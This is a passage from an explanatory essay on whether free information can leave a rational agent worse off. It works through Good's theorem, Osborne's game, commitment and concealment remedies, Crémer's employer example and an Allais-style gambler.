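# Whether losses from free information come from knowledge itself or from a lack of commitment power

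## Why free information should never hurt, and two explanations of why it sometimes does

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning it minus the expected utility of choosing without it. Utility measures how much a person wants an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for a rational person, this value is never negative when the information is free, meaning that it takes no money, time or opportunity to obtain. The value can be zero, since some information is useless.

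Free information nevertheless seems to leave a rational person worse off in many cases. A player in a game earns less because her opponent knows that she is informed. A cautious gambler pays not to hear part of the result of a draw before she bets. A reader finds out who the murderer is and no longer enjoys the novel. Philosophers and economists offer two explanations. The first is that knowledge itself can do harm. The second is that the losses come from being predictable and unable to commit, because information never hurts people who can bind themselves in advance or hide what they know.

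### Good's theorem and its proof

Good opened his three-page note with the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should bother to make new observations. L. J. Savage had already proved a form of Good's answer in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a sketch of it in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

The proof compares two ways of picking from the same menu of acts. A person who chooses now must settle on one act to cover everything that might be true. A person who looks first will learn one of several possible results, and can then pick the act with the highest expected utility given that result. Write Pr(e) for the probability of a result e, and EU(a given e) for the expected utility of an act a once e is known. The two options are then worth:

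- Choosing now: the maximum, over acts a, of Σ Pr(e) × EU(a given e)
- Looking first: Σ Pr(e) × the maximum, over acts a, of EU(a given e)

Looking at free information before choosing is worth at least as much as choosing now. Let a* be the best act for someone who chooses now. If she looks first, a* is still available after every result, so the act she picks does at least as well, given that result, as a* would have. Averaging over the results preserves this inequality. Looking first is worth strictly more unless some single act is best whatever she learns.

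In *Don't Look Now* (2017), Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick for each state the regime under which that state earns most. Choosing state by state cannot produce a lower total.

Their example is a bet on a horse. Suppose a bettor can stake $1 at even money, gives the horse a 0.5 probability of winning, and values every dollar equally. Betting is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0, the same as not betting. Now a tipster offers a free forecast. He is as likely to predict a win as a loss, and either forecast is right 80% of the time. If he predicts a win, she takes the bet, which is now worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60. If he predicts a loss, she doesn't bet and gets $0. Listening to him is therefore worth 0.5 × $0.60 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.30.

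She will still sometimes regret following the tip, because one time in ten the tipster predicts a win, she bets, and the horse loses. But Good's theorem is about her expected result before she hears the tip, and the four wins in ten outweigh that one loss. Even an accurate tip would have been worth nothing to her if she had started out 90% confident of a win and would have stayed above 50% after a discouraging forecast, because she would have bet either way.

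Ramsey had drawn the same thing as a curve. For the bettor, it shows the value of her best act against her probability that the horse wins. The curve stays at zero up to 0.5, because she declines the bet, and then climbs to $1 at certainty. The tip moves her probability from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, where the curve's heights are $0 and $0.60. Their average is $0.30, compared with $0 at 0.5. Because the curve bends only upwards, any evidence that spreads her probability out around its starting point either raises the expected value of her best act or leaves it unchanged.

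### What the proof assumes

Good assumed that a rational person maximizes expected utility. Anyone who does so satisfies the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two acts cannot depend on their outcomes in events where both have the same outcome. Many people have Allais preferences, meaning that they are extra cautious when a sure gain is available. These preferences violate the axiom and can give people reason to avoid free evidence.

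Good also assumed that the person updates by conditionalization, which means that when she learns e, her new probability for any claim is her old probability for that claim given e. Skyrms points out that she must also be certain beforehand that she will update this way and then choose the best act by her new probabilities. He imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst available act. Someone who expects to behave like that has no reason to want evidence. Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds even if she doesn't learn a specific proposition. It is enough that she trusts her later probabilities, in the sense that her present probability for a claim, given that her later probability for it will be r, is r.

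The proof also requires that looking not change the states of the world, which are the facts that determine how each act turns out. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry. Asked one last time whether he is sure it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Decision theorists use the term act-state dependence for cases where an act, including looking, changes the probabilities of the states that determine its payoff. The proof also requires that the outcomes be as enjoyable after looking as before.

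The remaining assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the things the person might learn must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Ahmed and Salow illustrate a violation of this assumption with an unmarked clock, a case they adapt from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The clock's single hand can point to any of 60 positions, which we can number 0 to 59. A glance tells the viewer where the hand is only to within one position on either side. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it points to 52, she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These are not a partition, because both are true when the hand is at 52.

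Somebody now offers her two bets. One costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the position is odd, and the other costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, each bet has an expected value of minus 10 cents, so she buys neither and loses nothing. Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions left open are even, so her probability for "even" rises to two thirds and she buys the bet on even, which loses. At every even position, she instead buys the bet on odd, which also loses. If she looks, she is therefore certain to lose 60 cents, and she can work this out in advance.

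She cannot avoid the loss by reasoning that evidence of "51, 52 or 53" arises only when the hand is at 52, because an inexact glance does not let her know exactly what her evidence is. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, so the description of the case must be wrong. Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle this. They argue that Good's theorem, which looks like a platitude, depends on a disputed view of perception. The case also needs a fairly flat spread of belief. If a glance left her 80% confident in the true position, she would benefit from looking. Looking makes her worse off only once she gives each neighbouring position more than 25%.

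### Savage's freedom to ignore

Savage gave a shorter argument that seems to bypass all of this. He wrote that knowledge cannot be a disadvantage because "the person is free to ignore the observation." In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler pairs this with a remark by the game theorist Martin Osborne, who agrees that a lone decision-maker can ignore information but makes an exception for games. In a game, other players may know that a player is informed, and in one of Osborne's examples the better-informed player earns less.

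Ignoring an observation means doing, after looking, what one would have done without looking, not forgetting what one saw. The freedom to do this does not harm someone who meets Good's assumptions, but she never has a reason to use it. When an observation favours a different act, choosing that act is better both by her new probabilities and by the plan she would have made at the start.

The freedom to ignore information would be useful only where an assumption fails, and there it is much less clear that a person has it. The viewer who has just glanced at the clock gives "even" a probability of two thirds, so she expects to earn about 7 cents from a 60-cent bet that pays $1. To ignore the observation, she would have to turn down a bet she now believes is favourable, and a person who always does what looks best at the time will not do that. Savage's remark applies to her only if she can stick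 to an earlier plan against her present judgement, which is already a power to commit.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, makes the point about people who are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike betting on unknown odds. Such a person can prefer one plan at the outset and foresee that she will want to depart from it once she has learned something. She cannot commit to the plan, because at the outset she chooses only the first step. Siniscalchi has her use sophisticated choice, which means that she predicts what her later self will prefer, treats that as fixed, and picks the best first step. If she then refuses free information, he argues, she does so to ensure that her later self will act as she now wants, even though the information itself still has positive value for her.

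In a game, the freedom to ignore information can fail to protect a player for another reason. An opponent who expects her to use what she knows will act on that expectation. If she privately resolves to ignore the information, the opponent's behaviour doesn't change, so it still harms her.

### Conditionality

Savage's argument works if we read it as a claim about policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes an act for each thing one might learn. Ahmed and Salow state this claim as a principle they call Conditionality: a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can freely do so. The bettor with the tipster therefore chooses among four policies.

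| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Bet whatever the tipster predicts | $0 |
| Never bet | $0 |
| Bet only if he predicts a win | $0.30 |
| Bet only if he predicts a loss | −$0.30 |

Two of the policies are constant, meaning they prescribe the same act whatever the forecast. These are the bettor's original options of betting and not betting, so the policies include everything the bettor could already do, plus some additions. The proof needs only the fact that adding options never makes the best one worse.

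The argument for Conditionality assumes far less than Good's does. The agent need not maximize expected utility, so the cautious gambler with Allais preferences can accept Conditionality. She only needs a consistent ranking of acts, with no cycles in her preferences. She need not conditionalize, because she need not learn anything. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a computer places a bet according to the metal a coin is made of, which the computer's owner may never find out. The clock case is not a counterexample to Conditionality either, because the available policies include buying neither bet wherever the hand points, which is worth $0 rather than a certain loss of 60 cents. A machine that could read the hand exactly would do better still, with a certain gain of 40 cents.

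Ahmed and Salow add two principles to get from Conditionality back to Good's theorem. Questions is the principle that every observation gives the complete answer to some question that one could have specified beforehand. The clock is a counterexample. Equivalence is the principle that a rational person who chooses after learning the answer ends up with the same outcome as if she had chosen a policy. The cautious gambler is a counterexample, because once she has learned part of the result she is open to acts that her best policy rules out.

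An agent commits to a policy by fixing it in advance so that she will carry it out even if another act later looks better. She then receives the value of the policy whatever her later preferences turn out to be, and Conditionality guarantees that the best policy is at least as good as the best uninformed act. This is the formal basis for the view that information never hurts a committed agent.

Conditionality's guarantee holds only if lengthening the menu changes nothing else. If an opponent plays differently because the agent has policies to choose from, or if a predictor has arranged the prizes according to whether the agent looks, then the constant policy "do what I would have done anyway" no longer yields what the uninformed act would have. The word "freely" in the principle has to exclude these reactions, which cause the loss in many of the disputed cases.

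### Two diagnoses

One explanation, which may be called the knowledge diagnosis, is that some of the losses come from knowing something or from the act of finding it out. On this view, Good's conclusion is false as a general claim. Schwarz takes this position in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* and offers four counterexamples. In one, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography until she learns who the villain is. Nobody has outmanoeuvred her, and her later self makes no mistake in switching to the biography. Swearing an oath to read the novel anyway would not prevent the loss, because the suspense would still be gone.

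The commitment explanation attributes the loss to what the agent cannot do with her knowledge. Siniscalchi's argument is one version of it, and Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, gives another from game theory. The usual demonstration that a better-informed player can earn less compares the equilibria of two different games, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Neyman objected that the other players' knowledge about her also changes between the two games. He embedded both situations in a single larger game, so that her information could improve while everyone else's stayed the same, and showed that she then cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

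The dispute is partly about what "free" means. Wheeler describes a piece of lore among Bayesians, the school of Good and Savage, that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. If information is free only when it leaves the odds and the enjoyment of outcomes unchanged, a spoiler for a novel is not free information, and the view that knowledge itself causes the losses is left without its clearest example. But any counterexample can be dismissed this way, and each dismissal makes the theorem less useful to someone deciding whether to look. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth uses the narrow meaning, where information changes only the agent's probabilities, and still finds cases in which she should refuse it.

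The rest of the disagreement is about causes. Many of the losses occur only when the agent has the information and cannot bind herself. Removing either condition removes the loss, so each side is right that the loss would not have happened without the condition it blames. The commitment diagnosis has an advantage here, because ignorance only returns the agent to where she started, while the power to commit lets her keep whatever use the information has. A commitment device is anything outside the agent's own reasoning that enforces a commitment, such as a contract, a bond or a machine. Someone who refuses to look because she does not trust her later self is using ignorance as a rather poor commitment device. But for a person who has no other device, "do not look" is still the right advice, and the knowledge diagnosis predicts it most directly.

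### Two decision theories and three questions

Whether an agent should look at free information can also depend on how she evaluates acts. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In Skyrms's version, she weights each state K, a causal precondition that her act cannot influence, by its unconditional probability: U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × U(A and K). Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that has the highest expected utility when taken as evidence about the world, so the weights are probabilities given the act: V(A) = Σ Pr(B given A) × V(A and B). The two theories usually agree, but they can differ when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. For example, staying in bed is a sign of illness but does not cause it, and only EDT, applied straightforwardly, counts the bad news against staying in bed.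 Skyrms concluded that Good's theorem fails for EDT and holds for CDT. Schwarz disagrees about CDT, giving examples in which an agent who follows it would rather not know.

Updatelessness, by contrast, concerns which probabilities the agent uses. An ordinary agent updates her probabilities by conditioning on what she has learned, and chooses by the new ones. An updateless agent always follows the policy that was best by her earlier probabilities, though no device forces her to. She still responds to evidence. If she is offered the racing tip, she bets when the tipster predicts a win and declines when he predicts a loss, as an updating bettor would, because the best policy prescribes this. The two agents act differently only when the best policy prescribes an act that is not best by the new probabilities.

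Three questions help to decide between the diagnoses in a particular case. The first is whether the loss disappears under concealment, when the agent learns something without others knowing or expecting that she has learned it. If it does, the harm came through other people's reactions, and so through the agent's predictability, the degree to which others can foresee how she will act on what she learns. Concealment makes no difference in the clock case, because the seller offers the same bets at the same prices whether or not the viewer looks.

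Commitment removes the loss in the clock example, since a viewer who had bound herself to buy neither bet could look as long as she liked. In games, a commitment generally has to be visible to work, because a secret promise doesn't change what the opponent expects. Concealment works only while the opponent doesn't discover it, so one remedy can succeed where the other fails. If neither helps, as with the spoiled novel, knowledge itself is the better explanation of the loss.

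Updatelessness also removes the loss in the clock case, without any commitment device, because by her earlier probabilities the viewer does better buying neither bet than buying whichever one the glance favours. In a case like this, updatelessness achieves only what the signed promise would. It might achieve more when the information reaches the agent before she has had a chance to sign one, since she could still ask which policy would have been best by the probabilities she had, or would have had, before she knew.

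## A game in which the better-informed player earns less

In Osborne's example, a player earns less because she knows more. The game has two players and two equally likely states of the world, ω1 and ω2. Player 1 picks a row, T or B, and at the same time Player 2 picks a column, L, M or R. Each cell below gives Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2.

| State ω1 | L | M | R |
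|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| Player 1 plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

| State ω2 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Player 1's payoffs don't depend on the state. He gets 1 from T whatever Player 2 does, and from B he gets 2 if she plays L and 0 otherwise, so he only needs to know how likely she is to play L. Player 2's payoffs do depend on the state. L is her safe column, while R is her best column in ω1 and M in ω2, but R and M each give her nothing in the other state.

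### Solving the game

Suppose neither player knows the state. If Player 1 plays B, L gives Player 2 a payoff of 2, while M and R each give her 3 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. If he plays T, L gives her 2ε, while M and R each average 1.5ε. L is better for her either way, so she plays it. Player 1 can work this out, so he plays B, and both earn 2.

Now suppose Player 2 learns the state for free, and Player 1 knows she has learned it but doesn't know the state himself. In ω1 she prefers R to L, because R gives her 3 instead of 2 against B and 3ε instead of 2ε against T. In ω2 she prefers M for the same reason. She therefore never plays L, so Player 1 would get nothing from B and plays T. He earns 1 and she earns 3ε, which is 0.75 if ε is 1/4. Each version of the game has only one equilibrium, so the loss can't come from the players settling on a bad one.

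The drop in Player 2's payoff from 2 to 0.75 combines a large loss and a small gain. If Player 1 had switched to T while Player 2 was still ignorant of the state, her payoff would have fallen from 2 to 0.5. Knowing the state raises it from 0.5 to 0.75. If Player 1 had kept playing B, knowing the state would have raised her payoff from 2 to 3. Player 2 is therefore better off knowing the state whichever action Player 1 takes, and her loss comes entirely from his switch to T.

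Suppose Player 2 gets an imperfect tip about the state, which is right with probability a, and Player 1 knows she gets it. Against B, following the tip earns her 3a on average and L earns her 2, so she ignores any tip that is right less than two thirds of the time. The threshold is the same against T. A tip below it neither helps nor harms her. If the tip is right 70% of the time, she follows it, Player 1 plays T, and she earns 3 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.53. Her payoff climbs back to 0.75 as the tip gets more reliable. The loss appears suddenly when she starts to follow the tip, then shrinks as she learns more. That is hard to explain if the knowledge itself causes the loss.

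Sharing the information wouldn't help Player 2. Wheeler compares the game to George Akerlof's account of the used car market, in which buyers know that dealers can tell good cars from bad and so refuse to pay more than the price of a bad one. Dealers can solve that problem by certifying their cars and backing the claims with a warranty. But if Player 2 told Player 1 the state, he would still expect her to play R or M, and would still play T.

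This game is consistent with Good's theorem, which excludes cases of act-state dependence, where an agent's act changes the probabilities of the states. For Player 2, Player 1's choice is part of the state because it helps determine how her own act turns out. Letting him see her accept the information changes how likely he is to make each choice.

### If Player 1 thinks she is ignorant

Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, considers a case in which Player 2 knows the state but Player 1 wrongly believes that she doesn't. Player 1 expects her to play L, so he plays B. She plays R in ω1 and M in ω2, and earns 3. The information now raises her payoff by 1 instead of lowering it by 1.25. According to Liu, this is because Player 2's decision to accept the information no longer affects what Player 1 is likely to do. Concealment removes the loss here, though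 Liu also describes a game with unknown odds in which it doesn't.

Player 2 doesn't need to hide her knowledge perfectly. If Player 1 thinks she is informed with probability r, he expects 2 × (1 − r) from B, because she plays L only if she is ignorant. He keeps playing B as long as r is below 1/2, so a mild suspicion doesn't reduce her payoff.

Her gain leaves him with 0 instead of 2. It also depends on his mistaken belief that she is ignorant. If they play again, he will probably have learned from the first round that she is informed, because an ignorant Player 2 would never choose R or M.

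### If she can bind herself

Suppose instead that Player 2, before she learns the state, visibly binds herself to play L with probability q and her best informed reply otherwise. Player 1 gets 2q from B and 1 from T, so he is willing to play B if q is at least 1/2. Against B she earns 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q, so she wants the lowest q at which he will play B. At q = 1/2 he is indifferent, and she earns 2.5 if he plays B. To avoid relying on how he breaks the tie, she can play L 51% of the time and earn 2.49.

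No commitment does better than this. Player 1 won't play B unless Player 2 plays L at least half the time, and Player 2 can't earn more than 3 from any other action. Without the information, her best commitment would be to L, which she would play anyway, and she would earn 2. So the information is worth 0.5 to her if she can commit.

She doesn't need to randomize, because she could instead promise to play L in ω1 and M in ω2. Player 1 can't see the state, so he still thinks L has a probability of one half, and she still averages 2.5.

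With ε at 1/4, the four results are:

| Situation | Player 1 plays | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player knows the state | B | 2 | 2 |
| Player 2 knows it, and Player 1 knows that she does | T | 1 | 0.75 |
| Player 2 knows it, and Player 1 thinks she doesn't | B | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 knows it, and has visibly committed to L half the time | B | 1 | 2.5 |

The commitment works only because Player 1 sees it. If Player 2 signed the same promise in secret, he would expect her to use the information and would play T, and she would earn half of 2ε plus half of 3ε, or about 0.63. A secret promise to play L every time would earn her 0.5. Both are worse for her than making no promise.

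### If she is updateless

An updateless player's best policy here depends on whether Player 1 responds to it. If he expects her to use the information and will play T whatever her policy is, she does best by using it. That earns her 0.75, while always playing L would earn her only 2ε, or 0.5. If he will play B regardless, using the information is again best and earns her 3. In both cases she acts exactly as an ordinary updating player would, so updatelessness gains her nothing.

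It does gain her something if Player 1 can tell her policy, perhaps from her reputation or because he is a good judge of character. Then the policy of playing L half the time is worth 2.5, and she carries it out with no contract or bond. An updating player can't get this result by being equally predictable. When she chooses, nothing she does can influence Player 1's row, so she prefers R or M to L, and he will foresee that. Compared with ignorance, being predictable leaves the updating player 1.25 worse off and the updateless player 0.5 better off, so predictability alone doesn't cause the loss.

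Player 2 can gain from playing L half the time even if Player 1 is unlikely to recognize that policy. Suppose Player 1 recognizes it with probability s, and otherwise assumes that Player 2 will use the information and plays T. Player 2's expected payoff is then 2.5s + 0.625(1 − s), which is more than the 0.75 she gets by always using the information if s is greater than 1/15.

### Why a visible first mover can't lose

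The result for commitment doesn't depend on Osborne's numbers. If Player 2 is ignorant, she has three fixed policies, one for each column. If she knows the state, she has nine, because she can choose a column separately for ω1 and ω2. Three of the nine use the same column in both states. If Player 1 sees her policy before he moves, he responds to each of these three as he would to an ignorant player committed to that column, because his payoffs are the same. The informed player can therefore secure any payoff that the ignorant one could.

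This is Conditionality applied to a game. Its guarantee holds here because the opponent reacts to the policy she picked, not to those she could have picked. The argument assumes that he breaks ties the same way whether or not she has the information, and that he hasn't already committed himself.

Extra options can hurt a player who can't commit, even if they give her no knowledge. Suppose Player 2 never learns the state but has a button that makes a machine play R in ω1 and M in ω2. Pressing it is better for her than L whatever Player 1 does. He knows this and plays T, so she earns 0.75. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proves a general equivalence between having more information and having more strategies. More information gives a player more strategies. Conversely, if a player has more strategies in one game than in another, there are two games of incomplete information with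 the same strategies and payoffs in which she is better informed in the first. Losses from information in games are thus a form of a more familiar problem, that extra options can harm someone who can't rule them out.

The information can also be about the other player's move. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes two firms that make the same product. To put numbers on the example, suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm can see the other's output before choosing its own, the firm that moves first makes 6 units. The follower's best response is to make 3, and it earns only 9. The follower would like to ignore what it sees and make 4 units regardless, but as Bertschinger and colleagues point out, it can't credibly do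 so.

Both remedies work here too. If the leader doesn't realize that the follower can see its output, it makes 4 units and the follower still earns 16. If the follower can visibly commit, it earns far more with the information than without it. A follower that can't see the leader's output could commit to making 6 units, and would earn 18. A follower that sees the output could instead commit to making 6 units if the leader makes almost nothing, and otherwise to making enough to push the price to zero. The leader would then do best to make almost nothing, and the follower would earn nearly 36.

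Bertschinger and colleagues also study very small changes in how noisy a player's information is. They prove that in almost any game, some small change gives a player more information but a lower payoff, unless one restricts which features of the game may change.

### A receiver who promises not to exploit what she hears

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer 2020) proves that commitment prevents losses from free information in a large class of games. In these communication games, a sender who knows the state sends a message to a receiver who doesn't, and the receiver then acts. The receiver may get free public information about the state before the message is sent. This information never hurts her if she can commit to a policy that fixes her response to each message.

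The proof uses a curve like Ramsey's. For any fixed policy of the receiver's, the sender's best message doesn't depend on how likely she thought the state was, because he already knows the state. The policy's expected value is therefore a straight line when plotted against her probabilities. She picks the best available policy at each point, so her payoff follows the highest of these lines. This curve bends only upwards, so free evidence can't lower her expected payoff.

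In one of Whitmeyer's examples the sender is a low, middle or high type. He earns 1 if the receiver chooses act l or act s, and nothing if she chooses x. The receiver's payoffs are:

| Act | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s | 13/24 | 13/24 | 1 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She thinks the sender is low with probability 1/4, middle with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/2. If she can commit, she promises to choose s if the sender identifies himself as low, and l otherwise. The low type has no reason to lie, since he gets the same payoff from s as from l. She earns about 1.385. But to keep her promise to a low type, she must choose s even though she knows that x would give her 1 instead of 13/24. If the low type expected her to choose x, he would never identify himself.

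Without commitment power, she can earn at most about 1.288, even if she can choose in advance to see only a blurred version of the messages. Suppose someone offers her a free public report that will either raise the probability of a high type to 2/3 or lower it to 1/3. If she accepts it, her average payoff falls to about 1.279. With commitment power, her average payoff stays at 1.385 because the same policy is best before and after the report.

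Making the messages less precise can sometimes achieve everything that commitment does. Whitmeyer describes an executive who must decide whether to close a branch that has a 2/3 chance of being viable. Its manager knows whether it is viable and can reveal this by investing or not, but he cares most about keeping it open. If the executive observes his choice directly and closes the branch whenever he doesn't invest, he will invest regardless. She then learns nothing, leaves the branch open, and is right two thirds of the time.

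If she could commit, she would promise to close the branch only half the time when he doesn't invest. The manager of a failing branch would then do as well by being honest as by lying, so he would tell the truth, and she would be right five times in six. She can get the same result without a promise by putting a middle manager between them who passes on the bad news only half the time. If she hears the bad news, she wants to close the branch, and if she doesn't, she wants to keep it open because it is 80% likely to be viable.

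Whitmeyer proves that this kind of selective ignorance always does as well as commitment if the receiver has only two acts and cares about the message only for what it reveals. With three acts it can do worse, as the three-type example shows. Selective ignorance is therefore sometimes a much better substitute for commitment than refusing to look at all.

A receiver who can neither commit nor blur is sometimes safe from losses caused by free information. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) considers receivers who care about a message only for what it reveals. Free public information never hurts such a receiver if there are only two states. It also never hurts her if she has only two acts and at least one of these holds: there are at most three states, there are at most two messages, or all messages cost the sender the same.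 Outside these conditions it can hurt her, because it may lead to a situation where the best equilibrium reveals much less. These results assume that the players always reach the receiver's best equilibrium.

### Neyman's objection to the comparison

Neyman's objection, that the usual comparison also changes what the other players know, applies to Osborne's example. We can combine both versions of the example in a single game by adding a lottery that decides whether Player 2 learns the state. Player 1 doesn't see the result and knows only that Player 2 had a probability r of learning the state.

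If r is below 1/2, Player 1 plays B, and Player 2 earns 3 if the lottery informs her and 2 if it doesn't. If r is above 1/2, he plays T, and she earns 0.75 if informed and 0.5 if not. In both cases she does better if she is informed. An increase in r from below 1/2 to above it hurts her whether or not she is informed. She earns the least, 0.5, when she is uninformed but Player 1 wrongly thinks she is informed.

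Whitmeyer summarizes Neyman's result as requiring other players to be unaware that a player has the information. In this example, a weaker condition is enough. Player 1's belief about whether she knows the state only has to be the same whether or not she does. He could be 90% sure that she knows it, and she would still be better off knowing it.

Neyman's argument about the cause of the loss is convincing, but if someone offers Player 2 the information in front of Player 1 and she can't commit, she should still refuse it. Accepting would raise r to 1, while refusing would keep it at 0. She would refuse so that Player 1 doesn't believe she knows, and she would be glad to have the knowledge without that belief. Defenders of the knowledge diagnosis can fairly point out, though, that people often can't learn something without others noticing.

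In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) consider a wider set of examples. In some of their games, information helps everyone. In others, it helps only the player who receives it, helps only a player who doesn't, or hurts both. They similarly conclude that the effect depends on what the players know about each other's knowledge, not on knowledge itself. The only games they find in which nobody has a reason to refuse information are zero-sum games whose players start with the same beliefs. Even small departures from these conditions can give a player a reason to refuse it.

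The later paper *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits every player. In these games, one available combination of payoffs is best for every player. A decision by a single person always meets this condition, so the ordinary value of information is a special case. Osborne's game does not meet it, because Player 1's best outcome gives the players 2 each, while Player 2's best outcome gives her 3 and Player 1 nothing. Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any set of possible payoffs that includes such a conflict, there is some game in which a player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

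### When commitment is worth nothing

If the inability to commit causes these losses, then information should be harmless wherever commitment would add nothing. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives conditions under which commitment adds nothing in a setting where a principal chooses a policy and an agent responds to it. The principal gains nothing from committing if, after any slight change to her best policy, the agent is still willing to respond in a way that would have given her the maximum payoff under the original policy. If the agent has a finite number of pure strategies, it is enough that the principal's payoff does not jump when she changes her best policy slightly.

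Player 2's payoff in Osborne's game has such a jump. It is 2.5 when she promises to play L half the time. If she lowers the probability even slightly, Player 1 switches to T and her payoff falls to about 0.63. Her best promise is the lowest probability of L that keeps him from switching, so she needs some way to stop herself from going below it.

Suppose we change the game so that B always gives Player 1 more than T does. He then plays B whatever she promises, and her payoff is 3 − q for every q, with no jump. She does best by never playing L, as she would without any promise. Information now raises her payoff from 2 to 3, and being able to commit does not raise it further.

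Combining Hancart's condition with the argument about visible first movers gives a more general result for games with one principal and one agent. Suppose an informed principal can earn as much without commitment as with it. With commitment, she would earn at least as much as an uninformed principal who could commit, and that uninformed principal would earn at least as much as one who couldn't. So free information can't hurt the informed principal if the players reach the equilibrium that is best for her.

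In one of Hancart's examples, commitment regains its value. One type of agent can choose whether to hand over evidence that reveals his type. A principal who can't commit would use the evidence against him, so he never hands it over. If she can commit to treating him just well enough, he hands it over. If her offer is even slightly worse, he withholds it and her payoff drops suddenly, as Player 2's does.

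### An employer who knows too much to threaten

Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) shows that an employer or other principal may also be worse off when it becomes cheaper to find out about an agent's performance. Threats motivate the agent only if the principal would carry them out. Better information can make it obvious that she would rather renegotiate, which gives the agent less reason to make an effort. For example, an employer who knows that a worker is good can't credibly threaten to dismiss him when something goes wrong.

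In a simplified example, a worker is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad worker always fails at his first task. A good one succeeds 80% of the time if he works hard and 40% if he doesn't. Hard work lowers his payoff by 2, and keeping his job raises it by 10. A success is worth 100 to the employer. Nobody works hard at the second and last task, because there is no longer a job to lose. For that task, a good worker is worth 40 to the employer, a bad worker nothing, and a replacement of unknown quality 20.

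If the employer sees only results, she dismisses anyone who fails, because a worker who fails has only a one-in-six chance of being good. Hard work therefore raises a good worker's chance of keeping his job by 40 percentage points. This is worth 4 to him, so he works hard. The employer earns an average of 40 from the first task and 28 from the second, for a total of 68.

If she can also see whether the worker is good, she will keep a good one even after he fails, since a replacement is worth only half as much. He knows this and doesn't work hard. She now earns 20 from the first task and 30 from the second. She gains 2 by choosing better workers for the second task but loses 20 from the reduced effort.

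Her payoffs under concealment and commitment rank in the same order as Player 2's. If the worker doesn't know that she can judge his quality, he works hard, she keeps him whatever happens, and she earns 70. If she can visibly commit to dismissing good workers after half of their failures, which is just enough to make them work hard, she earns 69. Both are better than the 68 she earns in ignorance. But a secret rule would leave her worse off than having no rule, because she would lose good workers without motivating any.

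An employer who can't make such a commitment can keep her distance instead, in what Crémer calls an arm's length relationship. This can motivate effort, and *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) shows that cutting the flow of information between a principal and an agent can also strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal his private information.

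## A cautious gambler who would pay not to learn

Osborne's informed player and Crémer's employer lose because somebody else reacts to what they know. The economist Maurice Allais published a pair of lottery choices in 1953 that produce a loss with nobody else involved. An official draws one of 100 tickets at random, and a gambler chooses between two options:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
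|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |

Most people take the sure million. Ahmed and Salow add a chance for the gambler to find out for free, before she chooses, whether the ticket number is 11 or lower, but not the exact number.

### Why she changes her mind

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for the gambler's caution. It starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In ordinary expected utility theory, the weight is the probability itself. Suppose this gambler uses the square of the probability, which shrinks small chances by a much larger factor than large ones. Suppose also that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for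 her.

The sure million is worth 1 to her. The gamble gives her a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, which makes it worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she prefers the sure million. If she maximized expected utility, the gamble would be worth 0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09 and she would take it.

Suppose she learns that the ticket is 11 or lower. The gamble then gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, so it is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.653. The million is still worth 1, so she switches to the gamble. If she learns that the ticket is above 11, both options pay $1 million. So if she looks first, she gets the gamble's payoff on every ticket, which she values at only 0.9901 before looking. If her utility rises evenly between $0 and $1 million, she would pay up to $9,900 to choose without looking.

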